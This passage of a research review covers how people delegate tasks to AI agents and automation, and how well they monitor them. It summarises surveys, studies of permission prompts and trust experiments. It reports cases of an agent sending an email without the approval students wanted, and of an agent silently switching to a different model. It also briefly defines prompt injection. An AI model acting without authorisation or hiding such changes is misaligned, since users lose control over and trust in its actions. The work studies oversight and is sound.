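Still, this doesn't show that nine people in ten wanted no oversight, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, not what the person would do afterwards. Someone who always looks over their calendar on Sunday evening would have no reason to mention it. The ratings also suggest some caution. People trusted a human-AI team more than an AI agent alone (3.43 against 3.02 out of 5), and on average they thought a task needed somewhat more than moderate collaboration (3.24). But that last item measured how much collaboration people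 thought success would require, not how much they wanted, and someone may think an agent needs watching while hoping to avoid doing it.

The answers show that people seldom thought of oversight unprompted. A household that tells an assistant to pay the bills and says nothing about checking the payments may still intend to check them, but it hasn't decided when, or who will do it.

### Is it the simplicity that appeals?

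For appointment scheduling, 76.8 per cent of the written answers asked the AI to act on its own, as did 70.4 per cent for translation. For support during emotional distress, 91.9 per cent asked for help or collaboration. Scheduling an appointment takes few steps, anyone can see whether the result is right, a mistake usually does little harm, and the task isn't intimate. Any of these differences from comforting someone could explain the gap, so the answers don't prove that people hand over tasks because they are simple and predictable.

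Wheeler and colleagues chose their scenarios to cover common activities and did not vary simplicity or predictability while holding other features constant. On average, about 58 people rated each scenario, so the 76.8 per cent represents some 40 people, and the researchers treat percentages for single tasks as a source of hypotheses. The nine areas are no better as a measure of simplicity, since the household area includes both finding a recipe and checking for gas leaks.

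An older survey, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), did ask people about these properties or similar ones. It collected about 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person considered one of 100 tasks, rated its characteristics and chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person in the lead with AI help, AI in the lead with human help, or full automation. Half the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it.

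The time or effort a task needed had no reliable relationship with how much control people would give the AI. Neither did agreement that a complex or unpredictable situation was likely to make the task fail. (Among people who imagined asking someone else, there was a weak correlation of −0.135, but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.) This item was the closest thing to a measure of predictability in any of these surveys, but it concerned the situation around the task, not how well the user can foresee what the system will do.

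The stronger relationships were with trust in the machine's ability (0.52 among people imagining the task as their own), the need for social skills (−0.30) and the need for creativity (−0.22). People preferred to give an AI more control over scheduling an important business meeting than over reading bedtime stories to their child, even though they thought failing at the scheduling would matter more. Only five people rated each task in each half of the survey, so comparisons between two tasks are little more than illustrations.

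*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of task simplicity. Twenty people worked on data analysis and visual design with two AI assistants. One tried to do everything itself, while the other automated only trivial or repetitive steps and guided the user through the rest. Full automation saved time on simpler visual tasks. The guided assistant gave people more control and a better chance to learn, particularly on exploratory and creative tasks.

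However, the fully automatic assistant tended to go wrong when a request had several parts, for example by colouring a whole spreadsheet when the user wanted only certain values coloured. Participants may have objected to these errors rather than to automating a complicated task. The surveys have a similar problem. People could prefer to hand over simple tasks only because they expect the system to get them right, and nobody has yet asked the question in a way that separates simplicity from expected reliability. Shao and colleagues observe that occupations with routine tasks and easily verified results tend to need less human involvement, but they base this on AI experts' ratings, not on what workers wanted.

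### Few people want full automation

Lubars and Tan found little support for full automation in 2019. The most common choice was for a person to lead with help from AI, and none of the 100 tasks had an average close to full automation. Averaging makes this result look stronger than it was, because each task had five ratings and could reach the researchers' threshold only if at least three of the five people chose full automation. People also disagreed widely, and cleaning the house was among the tasks they disagreed about most.

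Seven years later, 15.0 per cent of the ratings in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues were for handing over an entire task. It would be risky to conclude that attitudes have changed, because the two surveys offered different answer options to different kinds of people, and AI agents in 2026 can do things that respondents in 2019 had to imagine. In both surveys, most people chose an option between the two extremes.

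At work, too, few tasks drew strong enthusiasm. Workers gave only 7.1 per cent of the tasks that Shao and colleagues studied an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, where 5 meant that they wanted AI to do the task entirely. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task required, and for 47.5 per cent of the tasks, workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary.

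One explanation is that workers know of exceptions in their jobs that an outsider reading a one-line description would miss. Another is that they are protecting their jobs or their pride in them. The recorded interviews somewhat support the first explanation. Of the 28 per cent who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23 per cent feared for their jobs. One worker who wanted AI to do research added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." Such a worker intends to keep checking delegated work, at least at first.

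### Students with an agent that acts

The survey respondents rated descriptions of tasks, whereas participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) tried a real agent before rating it. The agent, OpenClaw, can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The participants were 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave OpenClaw five tasks, always in the same order, and rated it after each one.

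| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust depended on the task. The students would let the agent search, compare and plan without interruption, but they wanted it to stop before sending an email. All 20 commented that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

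The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user finds the work acceptable but regrets that the agent went ahead without explicit approval. They conclude that students would often tolerate imperfect output but not unauthorised action that others would see or that nobody could undo. The evidence for students' objection to unauthorised action is good, but the evidence for their tolerance of imperfect output is weaker, because four of the five tasks went well and there was little bad output to tolerate. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from how it was written rather than from the agent sending it without approval.

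The study also doesn't establish that irreversibility matters more than stakes. Submitting the wrong assignment would have been the most serious mistake, yet the students wanted less approval there than anywhere else. But the agent only said which file to submit, and the student could check it before submitting it. Emailing a professor is harder to undo, involves another person, and leaves the last step to the agent. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of these differences. They also note that the fixed order could have affected the ratings, and that another agent might have shown a draft first.

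Paying a bill is more like the email than the schedule, because it reaches someone outside the household and is hard to take back. If other people are like the students, they would want to approve the first few payments. It is unclear whether they would still want to approve the fiftieth, because each student sent only one email.

People can be impressed by an agent that hasn't earned their trust. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), 31 people tried two commercial agents on simple tasks. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents acted as if users already trusted them, without first establishing credibility.

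### Practitioners who answer permission prompts every day

Software practitioners have been approving agents' actions for much longer. Coding agents often show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action, such as deleting a file, before the agent carries it out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes. They then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were more widespread, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views may have been more likely to take part.

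Practitioners say they check more carefully when the risk is higher. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant an agent read access than other permissions, and 61.7 per cent would never give it sensitive data. Some interviewees also said they reviewed complex tasks more closely.

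When asked what affected how closely they oversaw an agent, 70.1 per cent of the practitioners mentioned important or risky work, and only 31.8 per cent said they paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably several times. This broadly matches the checking formula, but we cannot tell from the survey whether they adjusted by the right amount.

Time pressure also reduced checking. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and thinking, "I'm not going to read anything." He would have the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Checking less can be sensible when time is short, and testing is a kind of check. But a test finds only the faults it exercises, and the faults it misses are just as harmful under a deadline.

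Some people also stopped checking only because the prompts had become familiar. In the survey, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues warn that tools should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since users may just be tired or in a hurry.

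The answers are not fully consistent. Seven in ten respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, and a third said they skimmed them. Respondents may behave differently from day to day, or they may have described how they would like to behave. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have actually grown less careful. They cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its prompts, although the approval rate would also be high if most requests were harmless.

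### From the first answer to the sixth month

None of these studies went back to the same people later. Someone who told Wheeler and colleagues that they would want an agent to do "the entire amount" might still inspect its work every week for a year, and a student who insisted on seeing an email before it went out might be approving drafts unread within months. Both would have answered honestly. People who ask to approve each action want the power to step in, but oversight also takes attention, and nobody can promise how much attention they will have months later.

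People may not delegate the tasks they say they want automated. Shao and colleagues compared workers' ratings with conversation records from the chatbot Claude.ai for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use. Some of those occupations may be small, and a chatbot cannot do everything that an agent can, but the low share is a reason not to assume that people will delegate what they say they would.

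Another difficulty is that people form these preferences before they have encountered many of the failures. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it was easier to notice than users who found it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, but it is equally possible that the experienced group knew only about the failures they had caught. Someone whose agent had been failing silently for months would honestly say it had never happened to them, so their survey answer would match that of someone whose agent works perfectly.

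People do not always become more comfortable with an agent as they use it longer. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a person who had run OpenClaw for a few months and was "increasingly worried about prompt injection", an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The harm this person feared had not yet happened. Another user said OpenClaw could switch to a different AI model without notice, with "no error, just the wrong model answering". Someone who knows about that fault has a reason to check more often, but a researcher would need a record of their checks, as well as their own account, to find out whether they do.

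## Experiments on the decision to use automation or do the task oneself

The surveys did not show whether people hand over simple tasks because the tasks are simple or because they expect a machine to get them right. In an experiment, a researcher can vary how hard a task is and how often the system fails.

People who want to save effort have reason to hand over tasks that bore them, many of which are easy, such as paying a fixed broadband bill. But people who doubt their own ability have reason to hand over only the tasks they find hard, so they might keep paying that bill by hand and give the assistant their tax return.

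### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The best-known experiments on this choice used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis, describes experiments in which operators ran such a plant with three automatic controllers and could choose manual control instead. Some faults came and went and others persisted, and the operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published papers on this work in 1992 and 1994.

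They explained the operators' choices by the difference between the two ratings. An operator who trusts the controller more than his own skill leaves it on, and one who trusts his own skill more takes over. Two people who trust the bill-paying assistant equally may therefore choose differently if one has never missed a due date and the other misses one every winter.

Lee tested this with a statistical model that tracked trust and self-confidence over time and allowed for each operator's leaning towards manual or automatic control. The model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers, and it also described operators' choices in a further experiment with different faults. These figures are high for a model of human choices, but they partly reflect the operators' individual leanings, so they don't measure how well the ratings alone would predict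 a new operator's choices.

The operators also had a bias toward manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, reported that when disturbances spoiled manual control, very few operators switched to automatic. They continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. The effort of switching cannot explain this, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but they then had no real alternative, so the comparison is uneven.

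It is unclear how general that bias is. Muir and Moray, who also studied a simulated plant, found a strong correlation between trust in the automation and its use, and their operators preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it. But in a later replication with undergraduates, the operators used automatic control more often than manual. Muir and Moray also found that trust developed from faith, through dependability, to predictability, whereas in the replication dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Neither result suggests that people first come to trust automation because it is predictable.

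After a fault, the operators' trust took several trials to recover. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied an aid that helped people identify faults, and found that a failure changed people's trust more than a correct recommendation did, so one failure can undo the effect of several successes. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it made no difference to the plant's overall performance. If households react in the same way, they could trust an assistant less with payments after it files a paid invoice in the wrong folder.

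### Harder tasks and the choice of help

If self-confidence matters this much, people should use automation more on harder tasks. The early experiments found no such effect, but one of them varied many factors at once and another had only ten participants. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the prediction again in three larger experiments and found that the result depended on the experimental design.

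In a warehouse simulation, 155 students had to dispatch trucks as they filled up while also matching package codes. They could switch on an alert that told them when to dispatch, and it was right on 13 trials in 15. Harder codes cut correct matches from 93 to 81 per cent, but students switched the alert on at similar rates (60 and 55 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand also hardly changed. This is not very surprising, because the codes had become harder and the alert helped only with the trucks.

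Patton next varied the difficulty of the automated task. About 50 people steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others and had to work out which one was following them. They could use an aid that highlighted suspect ships. People used it on 52 per cent of trials with five ships and 63 per cent with twenty, but the difference across the four levels was not statistically significant. A further experiment, with 86 people in the analysis, used a wider range of ship numbers and found a much larger effect.

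| Number of other ships | 2 | 15 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty without the aid (1 to 5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust in the aid minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Trust in the aid rose only slightly, from 3.20 with two ships to 3.49 with 28, while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.17. So people mostly turned to the aid because they doubted themselves more. However, Patton collected these ratings after people made their choices, so relying on the aid may itself have lowered their self-confidence.

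Difficulty explained differences in aid use between tasks much better than between people. In the experiment with up to twenty ships, people who did badly on their own were no more likely to use the aid (a correlation of 0.007). In the later experiment, people who rated the task as harder were no more likely to use it either (−0.009). One reason may be that people judge their own ability imperfectly, as self-confidence in that experiment correlated only moderately with unaided performance (0.34).

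Such misjudgements could explain why people turn down useful help. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, predicted that the choice depends on how much more reliable the aid is than the person. Patton found at most weak evidence for this, since people whose accuracy improved more with the aid did not use it significantly more often. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* lists three ways people go wrong: they may overlook one of the options, misjudge its value or knowingly pick the worse one. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, also found that people chose poorly among several assisting agents in a question-answering task, and did better when an algorithm guided the choice.

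Findings on whether reliability affects this decision are also mixed. Patton's review of earlier work reports that one group of researchers found people chose a more reliable system more often, while another group found in several experiments that reliability did not change the level of automation people chose. A possible reason for the lack of effect is that reliability affects people's trust in the system but not their confidence in themselves. An increase in reliability from 90 to 95 per cent may do little to persuade someone who is sure they can do the task by hand without errors.

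Doing a task by hand first may make people more likely to choose automation. Students in the warehouse who started without the alert later chose it more often than those who started with it. The two groups did not differ in trust or self-confidence, so Patton suggested that those who started without the alert had noticed more clearly what it added. By that reasoning, a household that has spent a year paying its own bills would appreciate the assistant more than one that has never had to.

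### When handing over saves little effort

Patton's results don't rule out the idea that people delegate easy tasks, because her aids only gave advice, and the participant still had to dispatch the truck or name the ship. Switching on advice for an easy task saves almost no effort. Searching among 28 ships also takes more effort than comparing two, so a wish to save effort would produce the same rise in use as a lack of confidence. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would need a task that people find easy but tedious, and a system that does all of it for them.

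In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students sixteen small jobs on a website, such as editing a post, creating a user or deleting one. One group worked only by hand, another could also ask an AI agent to do the job, and a third was told to rely on the agent as much as possible.

The assistant saved clicks but not time. Students working by hand averaged 10.0 clicks and 48.2 seconds per task, while those told to rely on the assistant averaged 5.7 clicks and 46.6 seconds. The difference in time was too small to distinguish from chance. Students with a free choice averaged 51.9 seconds, which was not reliably different either. Someone who asks an agent to delete a post has to write the request, wait and perhaps check the result, and could have deleted the post themselves in that time.

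Even the students told to use the assistant often did not. Their use depended little on the kind of job. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each job that involved reading or deleting something and 0.25 for each update, and the differences were not significant. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use. Dizon and colleagues suspect a lasting disposition to trust machines, but they didn't measure trust, and some students may simply have settled into a habit on the first few jobs. The students' readiness to delegate deletions is also not good evidence that people ignore risk, since deleting a post on a test website harms nobody.

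Lee and See noted that people may leave automation off when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Repetition makes even a very small task worth that effort. A student who tells an agent to delete one post gets one deletion from the instruction, while a household that spends an evening connecting an assistant to its bank account has a payment made every week. None of these experiments let people set up an instruction once and benefit from it for months, so their results probably understate how attractive easy tasks are for set-and-forget use.

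People may also delegate more over time without trusting the system more. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, the odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22 per cent with each successive task, but their trust showed no such trend. They may have become tired, more comfortable with the AI, or better at the task. The analysis was exploratory, and participants' choices had no effect on the next trial, so the increase was only in what they said they would delegate.

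### How a belief about accuracy forms and spreads

New users have to guess how accurate a system is with little evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked how these guesses changed. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant and three kinds of task: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant's answers to be correct for 30 per cent of the grammar items, 60 per cent of the trips and 90 per cent of the pictures.

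Each participant received ten items of each kind, with the tasks in random order, for a total of 7,200 choices across participants. For each item, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to another. Those who ended one task believing the AI was ten points more accurate than others did started the next believing it was about three points more accurate. Some of that link might come from people who give high ratings to everything. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting belief in the next, apparently because it had shaped their opinion of the AI. Since the order of the tasks was random, this is better evidence that experience on one task affects beliefs in the next.

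Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on the next. That standard is strict, since the participants did not know how the researchers had set the accuracies, and seeing a system do well at one task gives some reason to expect competence at another. But that expectation may be wrong. A household whose assistant writes excellent emails may trust it too much when it starts handling the bills.

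Within a task, participants revised their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 50 per cent, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, should move to 54.5 per cent after one correct answer. At the measured rate, she would move only to about 52.4 per cent. The researchers inferred how firmly people held their views by asking how one right or wrong answer would change them, so participants moved less than their own forecasts implied.

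In the model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, ten more points of belief raised the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent. The two effects are fairly close in size, given the uncertainty in each, although Biswas and colleagues emphasise belief as the main driver. As in the pasteurisation experiments more than thirty years earlier, which used a very different system, people seem to weigh their belief in the machine against their confidence in themselves.

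The design can't show whether simpler tasks attract more delegation. People delegated more on trips and pictures than on grammar, but the AI was also more accurate on those tasks. It did worse than chance on grammar, so anyone who noticed this had good reason to answer alone. Because participants saw the correct answer every time, beliefs may change even more slowly in set-and-forget use, where people have stopped checking.

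### Errors the user would not have made

Slow changes of belief seem to contradict algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described in 2015 as the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues summarise the effect by saying that a few visible errors can reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, so that people reject an algorithm even when it is better than the alternative.

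The two findings may not conflict as much as they appear to. The half-speed figure averages over right and wrong answers, so the reaction to errors alone could be sharper. Participants also saw errors often, even from the most accurate version of the AI, and a mistake is less surprising from a system that gets one in ten answers wrong. Stated beliefs and choices can also differ. A person who lowers their estimate by only a few points may still decide to do the next item by hand if the two options were nearly equal to begin with.

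The kind of error also matters. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with a target-detection task in which an automated aid advised participants. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

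People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. Their overall performance suffered because they rejected help when they needed it. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. The participants seem to have reasoned that a system that fails at easy tasks cannot be trusted with hard ones. That is often sensible when judging people, but tasks that are easy for a person may be hard for a machine. Madhavan and colleagues suggested telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so that they could better judge when it was likely to outperform them.

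These experiments suggest that trust in a system that handles simple tasks can stay high for a long time and then drop suddenly. The user could plainly have avoided almost any error an automated assistant makes in paying a broadband bill. If the assistant pays €410 instead of €41, the household may also stop letting it handle foreign invoices, even though its record on those is unchanged. An error in converting a currency might damage trust less, because the household could have made the same mistake. These conclusions are extrapolated from short laboratory sessions in which the aid only gave advice and nobody lost money.

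The effect also depends on whether people can recognise an error. Tomašev and colleagues contrast objective tasks, where a result can pass or fail, with subjective ones such as designing an attractive logo, which need repeated feedback from a person. Biswas and colleagues used three tasks, all with correct answers, and leave subjective tasks for future work. When an assistant picks a dull film, the household may blame the film, its own mood or the assistant, so it is hard to say how far trust should fall.

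Bills have correct answers, but a silent failure, such as an invoice paid twice, cannot damage trust until somebody opens the bank statement.

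## Laboratory experiments on watching automation that rarely fails

People who check an automatic system may still miss its failures, just as someone reading a bank statement may overlook a duplicate payment. To measure how often this happens, psychologists have had people watch an automatic system, made it fail at chosen moments and counted the failures they caught. Most of these experiments used simulated cockpits, radar screens or control rooms, and people usually watched for no more than a few hours.

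### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In one of the two experiments, they did three tasks at once, controlling the joystick and the fuel by hand while an automatic routine corrected the engine gauges. Bagheri and Jamieson later borrowed these three tasks.

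The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either about 88 per cent or a little over half, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People with the constant routine caught 33 per cent of its failures, whereas people with the alternating one caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

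So the failures were not hard to see, but people missed them when the joystick and the fuel also needed attention. This does not contradict the vigilance research that Bainbridge relied on, which concerned watching when very little happens, whereas even the better routine here failed every few minutes.

It is less clear whether people stopped watching because the routine was highly reliable or because its reliability was steady. Some people in the steady groups had a routine that dealt with barely half of the malfunctions. They saw more failures than people with the alternating routine, yet this did not keep them alert, which suggests that steadiness mattered. However, in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, people with steadily high reliability looked at the gauges less than everybody else, which suggests that steadiness and high reliability acted together. Each of their groups had only six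 people, so the disagreement could be due to chance.

If Moray and Inagaki are right, the 33 per cent figure alone does not prove complacency. The comparison between groups is more informative, because everyone had the same screen and competing work.

### Rarer failures, better displays and trained people

A good autopilot fails far less often than once every five minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people only one failure per session, either early or late. Most people caught it when watching was their only task. Only about half did when they also had the manual tasks, and they did worse if the failure came late.

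The gauges had also been at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people might have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre, and people still missed failures when reliability was steady. Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the joystick task, but that did not solve the problem either. A household that puts its payments on the first screen of the banking app will probably see them more often but may still miss errors in them.

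The problem also affects professionals. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that experienced pilots were worse at detecting engine problems when an automatic system monitored the engines for them. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave professional air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close to each other. The aid helped when it worked, but when it failed to point out a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less.

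Practice with the system does not seem to help much. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training, and steady, high reliability again increased complacency. That is not much training, but in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Ordinary practice consists mostly of watching the system succeed, so there is little reason to expect it to make people less complacent.

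### A study that found no drop

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, looked for the same effect four years before Parasuraman and colleagues and largely failed to find it. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours as 16 aircraft moved along two flight paths. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which they could do only by repeatedly comparing numbers. For half of the students, a computer aid announced 22 of the 24 such pairs, missing one about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end.

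The researchers expected students with the aid to depend on it and overlook the pairs it missed. Each group had 20 students, and the aid missed two pairs per student. Students with the aid caught 35 of those 40 pairs, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone caught the first pair, and 15 of 20 students with the aid and 16 of 20 without it caught the second.

This result may differ from the later ones because the students had no second task that drew their eyes away. They did have to watch for three Xs that occasionally replaced an altitude, but that meant looking at the same numbers they needed to compare. In this respect the study resembles the experiment in which people had only gauges to watch and caught nearly everything. Thackray and Touchstone also suggested that the students took their role seriously. The researchers had told them that the aid would miss a few conflicts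 and that backing it up was an important part of the job.

The study was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. With 20 people in each group, the number who caught the last pair with the aid would have had to fall from 15 to 9 for the difference between the groups to be significant on an ordinary statistical test.

The aid did affect speed. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first pair it missed, twice the 14.1 seconds that students without it needed. This delay did not turn into a miss because they had up to 90 seconds, whereas people in the flight simulations had about ten. By the end of the session the times were close (26.0 and 23.9 seconds), mainly because students without the aid had slowed down. Their average time to find such a pair rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. People who do everything by hand also tire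 and get worse at it over a long session.

### Systems that are almost always right

Few of these systems were as reliable as the ones people now leave alone for months. The three automated search feeds in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) came closer. Seventy-three people watched them for 40 minutes, and the feeds made only two mistakes. In one, a miss, the system failed to report something it should have reported. In the other, a false alarm, it reported something that wasn't there. Only 34 per cent of people caught the miss, while 67 per cent caught the false alarm.

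That difference makes sense because a false alarm draws the person's attention to the mistake, whereas a miss gives no signal. If the bill-paying assistant wrongly flags the broadband invoice as suspicious, somebody will probably look at it, but nothing will prompt them to look at a forged invoice that the assistant classifies as normal. Each person in the study saw only one miss and one false alarm, so the exact size of the gap depends on the two events the researchers chose.

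An earlier experiment with many more failures found a similar pattern. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people watch several automated displays at once, which were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. People overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures of either kind when they were busier.

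The reliability of each display, however, hardly affected how well people caught its failures. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays, although the worst failed six times as often as the best. The researchers concluded that people by default trust or distrust such displays as a group. Keller and Rice had reached a similar conclusion in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, in which 36 people watched two gauges, each with its own aid, while tracking a moving target. A household that behaved this way would check electricity bills and tradesmen's invoices about equally, even if the invoices were wrong far more often.

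Other researchers have found that reliability does affect monitoring. In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the worse they monitored it, and realistic levels of reliability impaired monitoring severely. Monitoring also kept getting worse with experience over three sessions that tested whether people could catch a single failure. Displays that took more mental effort to read made these effects worse.

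The two sets of results are compatible if people judge a system as a whole and not by its parts. Someone who watches a 70 per cent display beside a 95 per cent one may form a single impression of the console, which the worse display's failures would lower. Someone whose displays are all excellent sees few failures that would remind them to check. If so, a household that occasionally had trouble with tradesmen's invoices would keep checking its electricity bills too, and people would check an assistant least if it had no weak spot. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

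### Where an unreliable aid stops helping

At the other end of the scale, an aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated where this point lies using 20 studies of diagnostic automation, which tells a person whether something is wrong but leaves the response to them. They fitted a line to the results, relating the aid's reliability to how much it improved on unaided performance. The line crossed zero at about 70 per cent reliability, below which people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

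An unreliable aid can do harm even though people are free to ignore it, because ignoring it means doing the whole task themselves, and people with other things to do are reluctant to take that back. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more strongly when people were busy, and inferred that busy people keep depending on an imperfect aid to save attention for their other work. The aid's frequent errors then go uncorrected.

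The figure is the point where a line fitted to rather different experiments crosses zero. Researchers and designers often quote it as a property of automation in general, but the crossing point for a particular task may be much higher or lower. The figure also combines misses and false alarms into one number, so two aids that are each right 70 per cent of the time can have quite different effects. In the experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, misses appeared to do more harm than false alarms, and a system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on the other task.

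A reliability percentage is especially misleading when faults are rare. If a fault occurs on one day in a hundred, an alarm that never sounds is 99 per cent reliable. Yet it misses every fault, and it does harm if people stop checking because of it.

The 70 per cent figure also can't be used to decide when a household should delegate, because Wickens and Dixon studied aids that report to a person who can check for themselves. Hardly anyone would keep an assistant that pays bills without asking and gets three in ten wrong. The figure also has no bearing on when people stop checking, which mostly happens with far more reliable systems.

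### Does trust cause the drop?

People may watch a reliable system less because they trust it more. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring fell as the system became more reliable, which is consistent with this explanation. In the dissertation behind those studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were also worse at monitoring overall.

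But reliability could produce both changes separately. People whose gauges seldom need attention may learn to spend their time on the joystick because that is where the work is. They may also rate the system highly, without that opinion causing them to watch the gauges less.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*, combined three experiments that measured eye movements and distinguished the three grounds for trust that Lee and See had described. People who trusted the system because of its past performance looked at it less often. Trust based on how the system worked, or on what its designers had made it for, showed no such relationship. This is what one would expect if people check less in response to a good record, and it suggests that a general faith in technology matters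 less. Still, three experiments are a small basis for a meta-analysis, and the correlation doesn't establish whether the trust or the reduced looking came first.

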